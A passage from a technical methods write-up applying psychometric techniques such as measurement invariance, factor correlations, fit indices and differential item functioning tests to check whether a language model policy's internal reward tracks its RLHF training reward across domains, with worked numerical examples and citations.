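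**Scalar invariance** fails when one indicator gives higher margins in one domain than in others at the same value of the factor. In coding, for example, the policy's judgements might add 0.3 to the longer response while the log-ratio and the probe add nothing. The researcher can see this only if pairs are oriented consistently. If all three indicators add 0.3, the factor's mean rises and scalar invariance holds.

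Lyu and Thompson (2026) show in *Right Order, Wrong Scale* that scores can differ widely in level while agreeing on order. They compared 33 configurations of LLM judges with workers who had rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupations. Every configuration ordered responses better than chance, but the judges' estimates of the share of acceptable responses ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, compared with 61.1% for the workers. Lyu and Thompson did not fit a factor model, but unequal intercepts would produce this kind of result. They affect reward margins less, because a constant added to the score of every response to a prompt cancels out when one score is subtracted from another.

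**Strict invariance** fails when an indicator is noisier in one domain. The factors remain comparable because the factor model estimates the noise separately, but raw margins do not. Sočan shows that even with equal loadings and intercepts, the same observed score can imply different values of the construct in two groups. If the factor's mean is zero in both, the expected value is

ω × C

where C is the observed total converted to the factor's scale, and ω (omega) is the reliability of the total. Suppose three readouts have loadings of 0.8 in both domains, with residual variances of 0.36 in chat and 1 in medical advice. If the factor's variance is 1, ω is 0.84 in chat and 0.66 in medical advice. A pair with C = 2 then has an expected internal margin of 1.68 in chat and 1.32 in medical advice. If the factor's mean also differs between the domains, that adds a constant gap.

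Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023), in *Does strict invariance matter?*, show that scalar invariance is enough to compare factor means when items have several ordered categories, but not when they have only two, such as yes or no. Recording the log-odds of the policy's judgement is therefore better than recording only its choice.

### Whether the two factors are the same

Six indicators can pass all four levels of invariance while the two rewards measure different things. Invariance shows that each reward's indicators work the same way in every domain, but it doesn't measure how closely the two factors are related. The central test is the correlation between the training factor and the internal factor in each domain. That correlation is 1 if both scorers measure one construct.

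Suppose all six indicators have standardised loadings of 0.8. Two indicators of the same reward then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. For indicators of different rewards,

correlation = 0.8 × 0.8 × factor correlation

If the correlations between the training and internal indicators average 0.60 in chat and 0.26 in medical advice, the factor correlations are

- Chat: 0.60 / 0.64 = 0.94
- Medical advice: 0.26 / 0.64 = 0.41

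In chat, almost all the disagreement between the raw margins was noise. In medical advice, the factors share only about 17% of their variance (0.41²), so noise cannot explain the disagreement. The arithmetic is the same as in Spearman's correction for unreliability, but the factor model has the advantage of estimating the reliabilities from the same data, and it can fail if the indicators do not fit the assumed pattern.

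To test whether two factors have a correlation of 1, the researcher can fix the correlation at that value, which merges them into one factor, and see how much worse the model fits. *AI Cartography* (2026) makes a similar comparison for AI benchmarks, between a model with one general ability and a model with a separate, uncorrelated ability for each benchmark. For rewards, the most useful model is between these extremes, with two factors whose correlation is estimated from the data.

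A correlation of exactly 1 is too strict a standard. With thousands of pairs, even a correlation of 0.94 may be statistically significantly different from 1, although the factors share 88% of their variance. The researcher should decide beforehand how high a correlation counts as the same construct. Psychometricians have a conventional cutoff for a closely related number, the heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT). This is the average correlation between indicators of different constructs, divided by the typical correlation between indicators of the same construct. With equal loadings, it equals the factor correlation, so it is 0.94 in chat and 0.41 in medical advice. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tested language models as substitutes for survey respondents, treats two scales as distinct if the ratio is below 0.85.

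With about 810 effective pairs per domain, as in the four-domain study, the confidence interval for medical advice would be roughly 0.33 to 0.48, well below any sensible threshold.

The factors also give cleaner estimates of scale and shift:

slope = factor correlation × (standard deviation of internal factor / standard deviation of training factor)

shift = mean of internal factor − slope × mean of training factor

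Suppose the factor correlation in coding is also 0.94 and both factors have a standard deviation of 1 in chat. If the internal factor's standard deviation in coding is 0.5, the slope falls from 0.94 to 0.47 because the scale has halved, even though the construct is the same. Comparing slopes between domains requires metric invariance, and comparing shifts requires scalar invariance too.

### Is factor analysis of language model data informative?

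Confirmatory factor analysis, the method used here, tests a structure that the researcher specifies in advance. In *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025) call its use on personality data from language models "both trivial and irrelevant". They point out that personality questionnaires often fail invariance tests even between human populations, so a language model that imitates people would almost certainly fail too. If models keep failing, the test cannot show whether their imitation is improving, and the researchers prefer to track how closely the simulated population follows human trends.

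Bai and colleagues' objection is a good argument against using pass-or-fail invariance as a measure of progress, but it depends on the goal of imitating humans. Comparing two reward scores involves no human benchmark and doesn't require assuming that a policy has a personality or a mind. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which applies factor analysis to benchmark results, calls the analogy with human testing mathematical rather than cognitive, because the method only models how scores vary together. The objection still applies in that the size of a difference matters more than whether a test rejects equality, so a factor correlation of 0.41 is more informative than a report that invariance failed.

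*Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) fitted the intended five-factor structure of a questionnaire on self-regulated learning to the answers of five language models. The fit was poor, with a comparative fit index (CFI) between 0.71 and 0.83, below the common standard of 0.95. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reviews similar failures with human personality inventories, but it also describes a method that analyses values in models' free text and largely recovers the structure that theory predicts. The results depend on the instrument, so the test can help distinguish instruments that recover the expected structure from those that don't.

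The usual alternative is to report internal consistency, most often as Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the number of indicators and their average correlation. Alpha can be high even when the indicators do not all measure one construct. In the medical example, the correlations are 0.64 within each reward and 0.26 between rewards. Alpha for all six margins together is 0.81, which many researchers would call good, even though the two factors correlate at only 0.41.

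Scales can also be reliable while the factor model fits poorly in real data. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument*, all five scales had an alpha of at least 0.93, but the confirmatory model had a CFI of 0.528. Allowing every item to load on every factor raised the CFI only to 0.646. The paper relies instead on the five factors reappearing in separate halves of the data. This is reasonable evidence of a stable pattern, but the factor model still describes the answers poorly.

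*GYROval* cites a larger study by Meyer and colleagues, which covered 56 language models and 29 questionnaires. Alpha was 0.85 to 0.96 when agreeing with every item meant a higher score, but it fell to around zero or below when half the items were reversed. The high values had mostly reflected consistent use of the answer scale. Three readouts that all favour longer responses could likewise be consistent because of length, not because they measure the same intended construct.

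### Deciding whether a model fits

The oldest test of fit, chi-square, multiplies the discrepancy between the observed and implied statistics by the sample size. To test a new constraint, the researcher compares the increase in chi-square with the increase in degrees of freedom. For the metric step in the four-domain study, an increase above 21.0 on 12 degrees of freedom is significant at the 5% level.

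Suppose slightly unequal loadings add a discrepancy of 0.01. With 300 pairs, the expected increase in chi-square is about 12 + 300 × 0.01 = 15, so the test will usually pass. With the study's 12,000 pairs, the expected increase is about 132, and the test will practically always reject, even though the loadings differ by the same amount. Software can score a million pairs overnight, and at that size the test will reject almost any constraint that isn't exactly true.

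Shared prompts make this worse by inflating the chi-square. If the design effect is 3.7, an uncorrected chi-square for perfectly equal loadings could average about 3.7 × 12 = 44, twice the threshold. The researcher needs a test that accounts for clustering. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) lists ignoring clustering as a common error.

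Fit indices are less sensitive to sample size. *Scale length does matter* gives the formula for the CFI:

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²_null − df_null)

The null model assumes that all indicators are uncorrelated, so the CFI measures how much of that model's misfit the factor model removes. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit per degree of freedom, and lower values are better. The standardised root mean square residual (SRMR) measures the typical difference between the observed correlations and those implied by the factor model.

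Most researchers judge each added constraint by limits that Chen proposed in 2007. According to *Determinants of higher education teachers’ intention to use technology-based exams*, the CFI should fall by no more than 0.010, and the RMSEA should rise by no more than 0.015. The SRMR should rise by no more than 0.030 at the metric step and 0.015 after that. *Artificial Intelligence Literacy and the Responsible Use of Generative AI*, a survey of 820 Peruvian students, shows why the indices matter. Constraining intercepts to be equal across types of university significantly increased chi-square (p = 0.020), but the CFI did not change, and the study accepted scalar invariance for practical purposes.

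A small change in fit means little if the starting model fits poorly. In *Anger and Anxiety as Sequential Predictors of Fatigue*, a study of 3,475 people, the configural model for anger had a CFI of 0.854 and an RMSEA of 0.206, far outside the usual standards. Constraining the loadings to be equal lowered the CFI by only 0.001, so the metric step passed. This shows only that the constraint barely worsened a model that already fit the data poorly.

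*Measurement invariance testing of the PHQ-9 in a multi-ethnic population in Europe* notes that the limits are based on only a few simulation studies, none of which examined more than two groups. The overall CFI combines misfit from all domains, so one deviant domain among forty would barely change it, just as it would barely change a pooled correlation. Some researchers use a stricter limit of 0.002. *Measurement Invariance in Longitudinal Bifactor Models* reports that this limit worked adequately with 800 cases, but detected only large differences with 400. The RMSEA can also mislead when there are few indicators. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fitted factor models to eight safety benchmarks. The CFI supported three factors, but the RMSEA did not meet the standard for close fit with any number of factors.

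It is better to simulate limits for the study at hand, as *Validation of the Parent-report Pandemic Anxiety Scale (PAS-P)* does for overall fit. To test invariance, the researcher can simulate several hundred datasets from the fitted model with equal loadings, each with the same numbers of prompts and pairs as the real data, and refit both models to each dataset. The limit is the fall in CFI that only 5% of these simulations exceed. The researcher should also compare each domain with all the others combined.

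### Reading a real sequence

*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* tested whether a 25-item questionnaire about digital skills worked the same way for simulated men and women. GPT-4o-mini answered the questionnaire while impersonating 153 men and 178 women.

| Level | Chi-square | Degrees of freedom | CFI | Change in CFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 1,114.49 | 520 | .954 | |
| Metric | 1,151.36 | 539 | .953 | −.001 |
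| Scalar | 1,423.97 | 558 | .932 | −.021 |
| Strict | 1,455.27 | 583 | .931 | −.001 |

The configural model has a good CFI, although its RMSEA of 0.083 is slightly above the study's limit of 0.080. Requiring equal loadings across groups barely changes the fit. Requiring equal intercepts lowers the CFI by 0.021, more than twice the study's limit of 0.010, so scalar invariance fails. Simulated men and women with the same self-rated skill answered some items differently.

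The indices give different results at the scalar step. The RMSEA, calculated from the chi-squares in the table, rises from about 0.083 to 0.097, a change of 0.014 that is just within the limit of 0.015. The study required both indices to pass, so scalar invariance still fails. The small change at the strict step doesn't support invariance either, because that step starts from a model that had already failed.

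The study's abstract reports full invariance between the simulated genders, but the study describes the evidence for scalar invariance as limited. By its own criteria, that result supports comparing relationships between the factors but not their average levels. If the groups were chat and medical advice and the items were readouts, a researcher could compare slopes but would have to find the unequal intercepts before interpreting a shift in average levels.

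### Errors that the indicators share

All six indicators score the same text, so their residuals may not be independent. A longer response, a neat list or a confident tone can raise several margins at once. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that simple scorers using only surface form reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons. Two scorers could therefore agree fairly often without either measuring quality.

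Correlated residuals can greatly inflate the factor correlation. With loadings of 0.8, each indicator has a residual variance of 0.36. If the residuals of the training and internal indicators correlate at 0.3, they add 0.36 × 0.3 = 0.108 to every correlation between a training indicator and an internal one. Subtracting this would lower the factor correlation in medical advice from 0.41 to (0.26 − 0.108) / 0.64 = 0.24, and in chat from 0.94 to 0.77.

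Errors shared only among measures of the same reward instead lower the estimated factor correlation. Suppose the readouts correlate at 0.64 with each other, as do the reward models, and 0.10 of each correlation comes from error shared only within that group. Even if the two constructs were identical, the readouts would then correlate with the reward models at 0.54, and the estimated factor correlation would be 0.84 rather than 1.

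The researcher can let a specific pair of residuals correlate, which uses one degree of freedom. This works if, for example, only the log-ratio and one reward model share a sensitivity to formatting. But if an error adds the same amount to all nine correlations between the rewards, refitting can't distinguish it from a higher factor correlation.

Where length is a likely confounder, the model can include each pair's difference in length as a predictor of every margin, so that the factors describe only what length does not explain. *Correcting Bartlett factor-score error for latent covariates* (2026) shows that such an adjustment can remove shifts in intercepts that depend on a measured variable, but cannot repair loadings that vary with it. The adjustment also removes any real preference for length that both rewards share, so the factor correlation is worth reporting with and without it.

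### When only some parameters are equal

When an invariance test fails, researchers often look for partial invariance, in which most parameters are equal across groups and a few differ. *Psychometric properties of the Dresden Body Image Questionnaire* describes the usual procedure. The software estimates how much removing each equality constraint would improve the fit. The researcher removes the constraint with the largest estimated improvement, refits the model, and repeats as needed.

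*The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) used multi-group factor analysis with groups that resemble domains. Its questionnaire asked people about threats from AI in three areas of application. Equal loadings narrowly passed a chi-square test (p = 0.052), but equal intercepts failed (p = 0.008). Releasing two of the 16 intercept constraints made the test pass (p = 0.094), so the remaining intercepts could anchor a comparison of averages.

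With three readouts per reward, this procedure is fragile. If only the log-ratio's intercept differs in coding, the probe and the judgements can anchor the scale. But if the probe and the judgements have both shifted by the same amount, the software will wrongly flag the log-ratio's intercept as the one that differs, because the other two agree. The researcher needs a separate reason to trust the anchors, such as accuracy on pairs with known answers.

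Some psychometricians think requiring measurement invariance is misguided. Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023), in *Why full, partial, or approximate measurement invariance are not a prerequisite*, argue that groups can be compared meaningfully without it, and *The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) argues that it is rarely appropriate for comparing cultures. *To Check or Not to Check?* calls invariance neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. Items may legitimately work differently in different groups, and invariance tests can't detect an outside influence that affects all items equally, such as a length preference shared by all three readouts.

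There is also some evidence that violations of invariance can be harmless. Bratt's *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* compared social and political trust in 39 countries, using data from 546,954 people. Simple item averages ranked the countries almost exactly as factor scores based on approximate invariance did. However, *GYROval* cites work by Meuleman and colleagues showing that violations distort conclusions, and Lin requires at least scalar invariance for comparing the average scores of humans and language models.

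Researchers comparing rewards can avoid much of this dispute because the central test does not need equal loadings or intercepts. The factor correlation in medical advice depends only on the medical data and is valid if the six indicators form two factors there, so a researcher can conclude that the constructs differ even after metric invariance has failed. The objection that invariance is too demanding matters mainly for shifts. If the log-ratio moves by 0.5 in a domain and the probe by 0.1, the data alone can't determine which shows the true shift, and any single estimate depends on an assumption about the anchor. Reporting the shift for each readout is then more honest.

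### Many domains at once

With forty domains there are hundreds of equality constraints, and removing bad ones individually becomes unreliable. In *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026), which used a 12-item scale in many countries, scalar and strict invariance failed in every version of the model, and the partial invariance model did not reach a solution. The study then used alignment optimization, which Asparouhov and Muthén introduced in 2014. "Alignment" here refers to aligning the scales of different groups, not to AI alignment.

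The method starts from the configural model, in which every domain has its own loadings and intercepts. It then sets the factor means and variances to make those loadings and intercepts as similar as possible across domains. The penalty grows roughly with the square root of each difference, so one large difference adds less to it than several medium ones. Suppose that in coding the intercepts of the three readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 higher than in chat, and all loadings are 1.

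- If the factor mean rises by 0.5, the remaining differences are 0, 0 and −0.4, and the penalty is √0.4 = 0.63.
- If the factor mean rises by 0.37, the average of the three, the remaining differences are 0.13, 0.13 and −0.27, and the penalty is about 1.25.

Alignment therefore attributes a shift of 0.5 to the internal reward and treats the third readout as the exception. Like partial invariance, it assumes most parameters are nearly equal. The study of trust in scientists accepted a solution only if fewer than 20% of the parameters differed between groups and a second measure of similarity was also satisfactory.

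*Deep Neural Networks for Detecting Statistical Model Misspecifications* (2021) describes simulations of alignment with as many as 60 groups. In other simulations, with two to six groups, alignment detected unequal loadings much less reliably than unequal thresholds, which are the equivalent of intercepts for yes-or-no items. For rewards, alignment should therefore be better at detecting a shifted readout than one whose scale has changed.

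A related approach, Bayesian approximate invariance, lets every parameter vary slightly between domains. *Approximate Measurement Invariance* explains that partial invariance instead treats small differences as exactly zero and leaves large ones free. Approximate invariance suits domains where many small differences are more plausible than a few large ones.

Moderated factor analysis drops the need for separate groups. It makes each parameter depend on properties of the prompt or the pair, for example

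loading = λ₀ + λ₁ × (difference in length) + λ₂ × (medical prompt)

where the last term is 1 for medical prompts and 0 for others. If λ₂ is still clearly different from zero when length is in the equation, a difference in length between domains does not explain the change in loading. With many properties, researchers can add a penalty that sets small effects to zero, a version known as regularised moderated nonlinear factor analysis.

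The factor correlation can also depend on such properties. A researcher could measure how closely each test prompt resembles the prompts used in RLHF, then estimate how the correlation between the training and internal factors changes with that resemblance. This would test whether the two rewards diverge where the policy had less training, without dividing the prompts into domains.

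## Testing for domain differences at equal training reward

Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis tests whether the policy is equally likely in every domain to prefer a response that the reward model favours by a given amount. This test is narrower than factor analysis, but it requires only the training margin and one readout, rather than several indicators of each reward.

### From exam questions to response pairs

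Much of the practice of DIF analysis comes from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American exam organisation. The table matches the parts of an exam to the parts of a reward comparison.

| Exam | Reward comparison |
|---|---|
| A person who takes the exam | A pair of responses to one prompt |
| One question | One readout of the policy's preference |
| A correct answer | A preference for the longer response |
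| Total score, used to match people | Training margin, longer minus shorter |
| Reference group and focal group | General chat and, for example, medical advice |

The policy prefers the longer response if the internal margin is positive. Preferring it is neither right nor wrong.

Psychometricians call a difference in raw preference rates "impact", which is distinct from DIF. If the policy prefers the longer response in 60% of chat pairs and 74% of medical pairs, the reason may be that the reward model scores the longer response higher more often in medical pairs.

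Puri and Prakash's results show that raw rates can be hard to interpret. After training on medical pairs with the harmful answer marked as preferred, their reward model favoured the harmful response in 55% of pairs about relationships and 100% of pairs about home safety. The DPO-trained language model showed the opposite order, with 79% for relationships and 56% for home safety. But its rates before training were 47% and 15%, so training raised its rate more in home safety than in relationships. A DIF test would compare pairs from the two domains at the same reward-model margin. It could use only pairs in which the reward model favoured the harmful response, because home safety had no others.

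A pair also differs from an exam question because it has two parts, and either can cause DIF. Psychologists have the same problem with forced-choice questionnaires, in which people choose between statements. Montoya (2024) asked what practical difference it makes whether DIF belongs to a statement or to a comparison, in *Developing differential item functioning (DIF) testing methods for use in forced-choice assessments*, a review of a planned simulation study. The distinction matters for rewards because the same bias can cause DIF in some pairs and none in others. If the internal reward adds half a point for caution, for example, the addition cancels when both responses are equally cautious. One unusual response can also affect four of a prompt's ten pairs.

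### Logistic regression

The standard test fits one equation to the pairs from both domains:

logit P = a + b × margin + c × domain + d × margin × domain

P is the probability that the policy prefers the longer response, and logit P is its log odds, log(P/(1 − P)). Margin is the training margin, and domain is 0 for chat and 1 for medical advice. With more domains, each one except chat has its own c and d.

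The coefficient c measures uniform DIF. If a is 0, b is 1 and c is 0.7, the policy prefers the longer response in 50% of chat pairs and 67% of medical pairs when the training margin is zero. The coefficient d measures non-uniform DIF. If c is instead 0 and d is −0.5, the rates are equal at a margin of zero, but at a margin of 2 they are 88% for chat pairs and 73% for medical pairs.

To test for each kind, the researcher fits the equation with the margin alone, then adds c, then d, checking how much the fit improves at each step. Derek Briggs does this in a tutorial also called *Differential Item Functioning*, using a 31-question mathematics test taken by 755 female and 745 male students. On question 20, 16% of the female students and 28% of the male students answered correctly. Adding gender reduced the deviance, a measure of misfit, by 18.5, when a reduction of 3.8 would be significant at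 the 5% level. Adding the interaction reduced it by only 0.002. Male students therefore had an advantage on this question over female students with the same total score, and the advantage was about the same, in log odds, for weak and strong students.

### What a choice leaves out

Exam answers are usually right or wrong, but most readouts return a number. The researcher can keep it by fitting the same equation to the margins:

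internal margin = a + b × training margin + c × domain + d × training margin × domain + noise

Now c is a shift in points of internal reward and d is a change in slope. If the policy has a half-point preference for the longer response only in medical advice, that preference appears as c = 0.5.

A test on internal margins is more precise than a test on choices. If the noise is normal, a choice carries at most 64% of the information that the margin carries about a shift, so a test on choices needs at least 57% more pairs for the same precision. It needs only 57% more when the pairs are near-ties. When the expected internal margin is two standard deviations of noise away from zero, the policy nearly always makes the same choice, and a test on choices needs almost eight times as many pairs.

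Choices also can't separate a difference in slope from a difference in noise. Suppose internal margins equal training margins plus noise with a standard deviation of 1 in chat and 2 in medical advice. At a training margin of 2, the policy prefers the longer response in 98% of chat pairs and 84% of medical pairs. The logistic test detects non-uniform DIF, although only the noise differs. Conversely, if every internal margin in medical advice is half what it would be in chat, including its noise, the choices are the same in both domains and the logistic test detects no DIF, although the slope differs.

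| What is different in medical advice | Test on choices | Test on margins |
|---|---|---|
| The internal reward adds 0.5 to the longer response | Uniform DIF | c = 0.5 |
| All internal margins halve, including the noise | Nothing | d = −0.5, with less noise |
| The noise doubles | Non-uniform DIF | c = 0 and d = 0, with more noise |

The test on margins should therefore usually be the main one. A test on choices is safer when only the order of the scores can be trusted, as after training without a KL penalty. It is also unaffected if internal margins level off when the training margin is large, which could look like a change of slope in the test on margins. Some readouts, such as a judgement from a policy whose token probabilities are hidden, provide only a choice.

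### The Mantel-Haenszel method

An older method needs no regression. The researcher groups pairs with similar training margins into strata, compares the domains within each stratum, and combines the results. Suppose each of three strata has 100 pairs from chat and 100 from medical advice, all from different prompts.

| Training margin | Chat: longer preferred | Medical: longer preferred | Odds ratio |
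|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 57 | 0.50 |
| Middle | 60 | 75 | 0.50 |
| High | 80 | 89 | 0.49 |

In the low stratum, the odds of preferring the longer response are 40/60 in chat and 57/43 in medical advice, so the odds ratio of chat to medical advice is 0.50. The common odds ratio combines all the strata. For each stratum, the number of chat pairs in which the policy preferred the longer response is multiplied by the number of medical pairs in which it preferred the shorter one, then divided by the stratum's 200 pairs. The numerator is the sum of these results, and the denominator is the same sum with longer and shorter exchanged.

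- Top: (40 × 43 + 60 × 25 + 80 × 11) / 200 = 20.5
- Bottom: (60 × 57 + 40 × 75 + 20 × 89) / 200 = 41
- Common odds ratio: 20.5 / 41 = 0.50

At the same training margin, the odds that the policy prefers the longer response are twice as high in medical advice as in chat. The difference in percentage points falls from 17 in the low stratum to 9 in the high one, because the chat rate in the high stratum is already 80% and has less room to rise.

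ETS converts the odds ratio to a scale called delta:

delta = −2.35 × ln(0.50) = 1.63

A positive delta means that the focal group, here medical advice, is more likely to give the response in question. ETS then puts each item into one of three classes:

- **A (negligible):** delta is less than 1 in size, or not significantly different from zero.
- **C (large):** delta is at least 1.5 in size and significantly greater than 1.
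- **B (moderate):** everything else.

The standard error of delta in the example is about 0.44. The estimate of 1.63 is 3.7 standard errors above zero, so the result is not class A. But it is only 1.4 standard errors above 1, and a one-sided test at the 5% level requires 1.64, so the result is class B even though the estimate exceeds 1.5. With twice as many pairs and the same percentages, the standard error would be 0.31 and the result would be class C.

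If the pairs shared prompts, a design effect of 3.7 would raise the standard error to 0.84. Delta would then no longer differ significantly from zero, so the result would be class A. The classes therefore depend heavily on the amount of data. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) examines how strict the flagging rules are and how large a sample they need.

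The cutoffs are conventions for exams. When the policy is evenly split in chat, a delta of 1 means it prefers the longer response in 60% of medical pairs, and a delta of 1.5 means 65%. A researcher who cares about a smaller difference should set a lower cutoff before running the test.

An item can reach statistical significance without exceeding the delta cutoff, or the reverse. In Briggs's mathematics test, eight of the 31 questions were significant at the 5% level, but only three of those had an absolute delta above 1. AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.metrics.validity* (2026), part of a library for AI evaluation, flags any item with an absolute delta above 1, without a significance test. With a total of 100 pairs per domain instead of 300, it would flag a domain with no DIF about 16% of the time. It also divides the focal group's odds by the reference group's but keeps the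 minus sign in the formula, so the example would have a delta of −1.63.

The direction of an effect is easy to get wrong. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) compared six chatbots with students on a chemistry test and a university entrance exam. The paper treated disagreements between the logistic and Mantel-Haenszel methods as a sign of statistical artefacts. But all 20 questions that both methods flagged have opposite directions in the two sets of results. In chemistry, students had the higher raw score on every question that Mantel-Haenszel labelled a chatbot advantage. A reversed sign in the Mantel-Haenszel results would explain this better than noise. It takes a few minutes to plant a known shift in simulated data and check that the software reports its direction correctly.

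The Mantel-Haenszel method can also miss non-uniform DIF entirely. Suppose that, in three strata with 100 pairs per domain, the policy prefers the longer response in 12, 50 and 88 chat pairs and in 27, 50 and 73 medical pairs. The differences in the first and third strata cancel, so the common odds ratio is 1 and delta is zero. A change of scale produces this pattern, so for rewards the method is best used as a check on the logistic test.

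### Is the training margin the right thing to match on?

In an exam, the matching variable is usually the total score, which includes the questions being tested for DIF. If several of those questions have DIF, they distort the total. The training margin avoids this problem because it comes from a separate network and contains no part of the readout.

The meaning of a flag depends on how the researcher uses the training margin. If the researcher uses it as the function that the policy trained on, it is exact. When the reward model gives two pairs the same margin of 1, any difference between their internal margins is by definition a departure from that function.

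As a measure of quality, the training margin is fallible. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined surface features of responses, such as verbosity, and found that on average they correlated at 0.36 with the preferences of trained models and at −0.12 with those of people. Even random error is enough to produce false DIF when the domains have different averages. Suppose training margins have a reliability of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1 in both domains, with an average of 0 in chat and 0.5 in medical advice. The best estimate of the true difference in quality behind an observed margin is

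0.8 × observed margin + 0.2 × domain average

For an observed margin of 1, this is 0.8 in chat and 0.9 in medical advice. A policy that followed quality perfectly in both domains would therefore have an internal margin 0.10 higher in medical advice at every training margin. This difference would appear in the test as uniform DIF, and it would probably be significant with a few thousand independent pairs.

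The researcher can remove the gap by matching on these estimates instead of the observed margins. They can also average the margins of three reward models trained on the same data, which raises the reliability to about 0.92 and cuts the false gap to about 0.04. But the policy never trained on that average, so the comparison no longer tests whether the policy reproduces its training reward. For that question, the 0.10 gap is real, though it may show only that the policy did not learn the reward model's quirks.

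Wide strata cause a similar problem. With the same averages of 0 and 0.5, suppose the researcher divides the margins at −0.5 and 0.5. The average training margin is still 0.12 higher for medical pairs in the lowest stratum and 0.16 higher in the highest, so pairs in the same stratum are not fully matched. Using more strata reduces the mismatch, and regression on the exact margin avoids it.

The reward model may also treat domains differently. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) studied how reward models score the same items in several languages. Part of the bias was a constant for each language, which cancels in a margin between two responses in that language. But after removing each language's average, the study still found that 18.8% of the variance in scores came from particular items scoring differently in particular languages. Neither a constant for each language nor a margin can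 correct this. A DIF test would attribute the resulting discrepancy to the policy, so rater-by-domain models treat both scorers as fallible.

Pairs matched on training reward can also differ in which qualities produce that reward. Suppose the training reward is correctness plus tone, while the internal reward in every domain is correctness plus half of tone. If coding pairs differ only in correctness and chat pairs only in tone, a training margin of 1 corresponds to an internal margin of 1 in coding and 0.5 in chat. The test then finds a difference between the domains, even though the policy weighs each quality the same way in both.

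Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) found in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* that changing the matching variable can remove nearly all the differences a test flags. They tested whether models from OpenAI and Anthropic refused the same harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety benchmark, when the models were equally good at refusing overall. With one overall score as the matching variable, the Mantel-Haenszel test flagged 13 of 398 requests. When they matched on separate scores for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text, the test flagged only one.

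The obvious explanation is that the overall score mixed different abilities. But as Stewart and colleagues point out, the separate scores come from the same requests that the test examines, so they could also have absorbed real differences between the developers. For rewards, a researcher can avoid this ambiguity by adding the reward model's scores for separate criteria, if it has them, to the regression, because those scores don't come from the policy.

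### Anchors

The coefficient c for medical advice is the intercept in medical advice minus the intercept in chat. If chat is the unusual domain, all the others will seem to have shifted in the opposite direction, so the researcher needs an anchor, a domain assumed to be free of DIF.

The 2026 review *Differential Item Functioning*, by Gabriel Wallin and Qi Huang, gives an example with five exam questions. The true shifts between two groups are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. If the analyst takes the fifth question as the anchor, its shift is set to 0, so the five shifts become −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0. The second group's average ability rises by 0.8 to compensate. Both descriptions fit the answers equally well, so the analyst cannot tell from the data which anchor is right. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) likewise warns that the choice of anchor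 strongly affects the tests of individual questions and that there is no obvious way to choose one.

The traditional solution is purification. The analyst starts with every item as an anchor, removes any that the test flags, and repeats. For an example with domains instead of items, suppose the regression on margins gives intercepts of 0.02 in chat, −0.03 in coding, 0.50 in medical advice and 0.05 for requests that should be refused, each with a standard error of 0.06.

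1. The researcher compares each domain with the average of the other three. Medical advice is 0.49 higher, but chat is 0.15 lower and coding 0.22 lower, because medical advice has raised the average they are compared with. The test flags all three.
2. Only the refusal domain is left as an anchor. Compared with it, chat and coding are well within the noise, so they become anchors again. Medical advice is still 0.45 higher.
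3. With three anchors, medical advice is again 0.49 higher and nothing else stands out. The set of flagged domains no longer changes, so the procedure stops.

Purification works here, although its first round was wrong about two healthy domains. It is less dependable when many items differ in the same direction. According to Halpin (2025), in *Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling*, it fails to control false alarms when about a quarter or more of the items differ this way, a threshold that a single domain reaches in a study of four. Wallin and Huang add that a stable set of anchors may still contain DIF, since each round's anchors determine the scale used to judge them in the next round.

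Halpin's alternative treats items with DIF as outliers. Each item provides an estimate of the difference between the two groups, and items without DIF provide about the same estimate. The method estimates the value that most items share, giving an item less weight the further its estimate is from that value, and zero weight beyond a limit. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the limit is 1.96 standard errors.

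In the example, the researcher could start from the median of the four intercepts, 0.035. The intercept for medical advice is nearly eight standard errors from the median and gets no weight, so the estimate settles close to 0.01, the average of the other three. Halpin developed the method for exam questions and two groups of people, so his proofs don't cover applying it to the intercepts of several domains.

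Robust scaling needs no anchors chosen in advance, but it can fail once half of the items have DIF. Halpin describes the theoretical guarantee below that point as weak and supports the guarantee with simulations. For example, if coding also had an intercept of 0.50, the researcher could say that coding and medical advice have shifted by about 0.5, or that chat and refusals have shifted by about −0.5, and comparing the domains could not show which description is correct.

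In a more extreme case, all domains share the same shift, and the test finds no DIF. For example, if the internal reward adds 0.5 to the longer response everywhere, every intercept is 0.5 and every c is zero. The same happens with exams. For its anchors, *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* used the quarter of benchmark questions whose difficulty ranks varied least between languages. If translation makes all the questions harder by the same amount, their ranks do not change, so the method attributes the difference to the language as a whole.

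At the optimum, the log-ratio's margins equal the training margins, so a researcher who knows β can test directly whether a is 0 and b is 1 in each domain, without an anchor. This test would reveal the common shift of 0.5 and show which two domains had shifted in the tied example.

Without β, the log-ratio margins have an unknown unit. The researcher can still see that the policy favours the longer response when the reward model scores both responses equally, because changing the unit does not move zero. But they cannot determine the size of that preference in reward points, or any change of scale shared by all domains. Even with β, incomplete training can lower b in every domain, and the log-ratio's sensitivity to length can raise a. A probe or the policy's own judgements have no predicted value, so a shift shared by all domains may only be a bias of the readout.

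### Correcting for many tests

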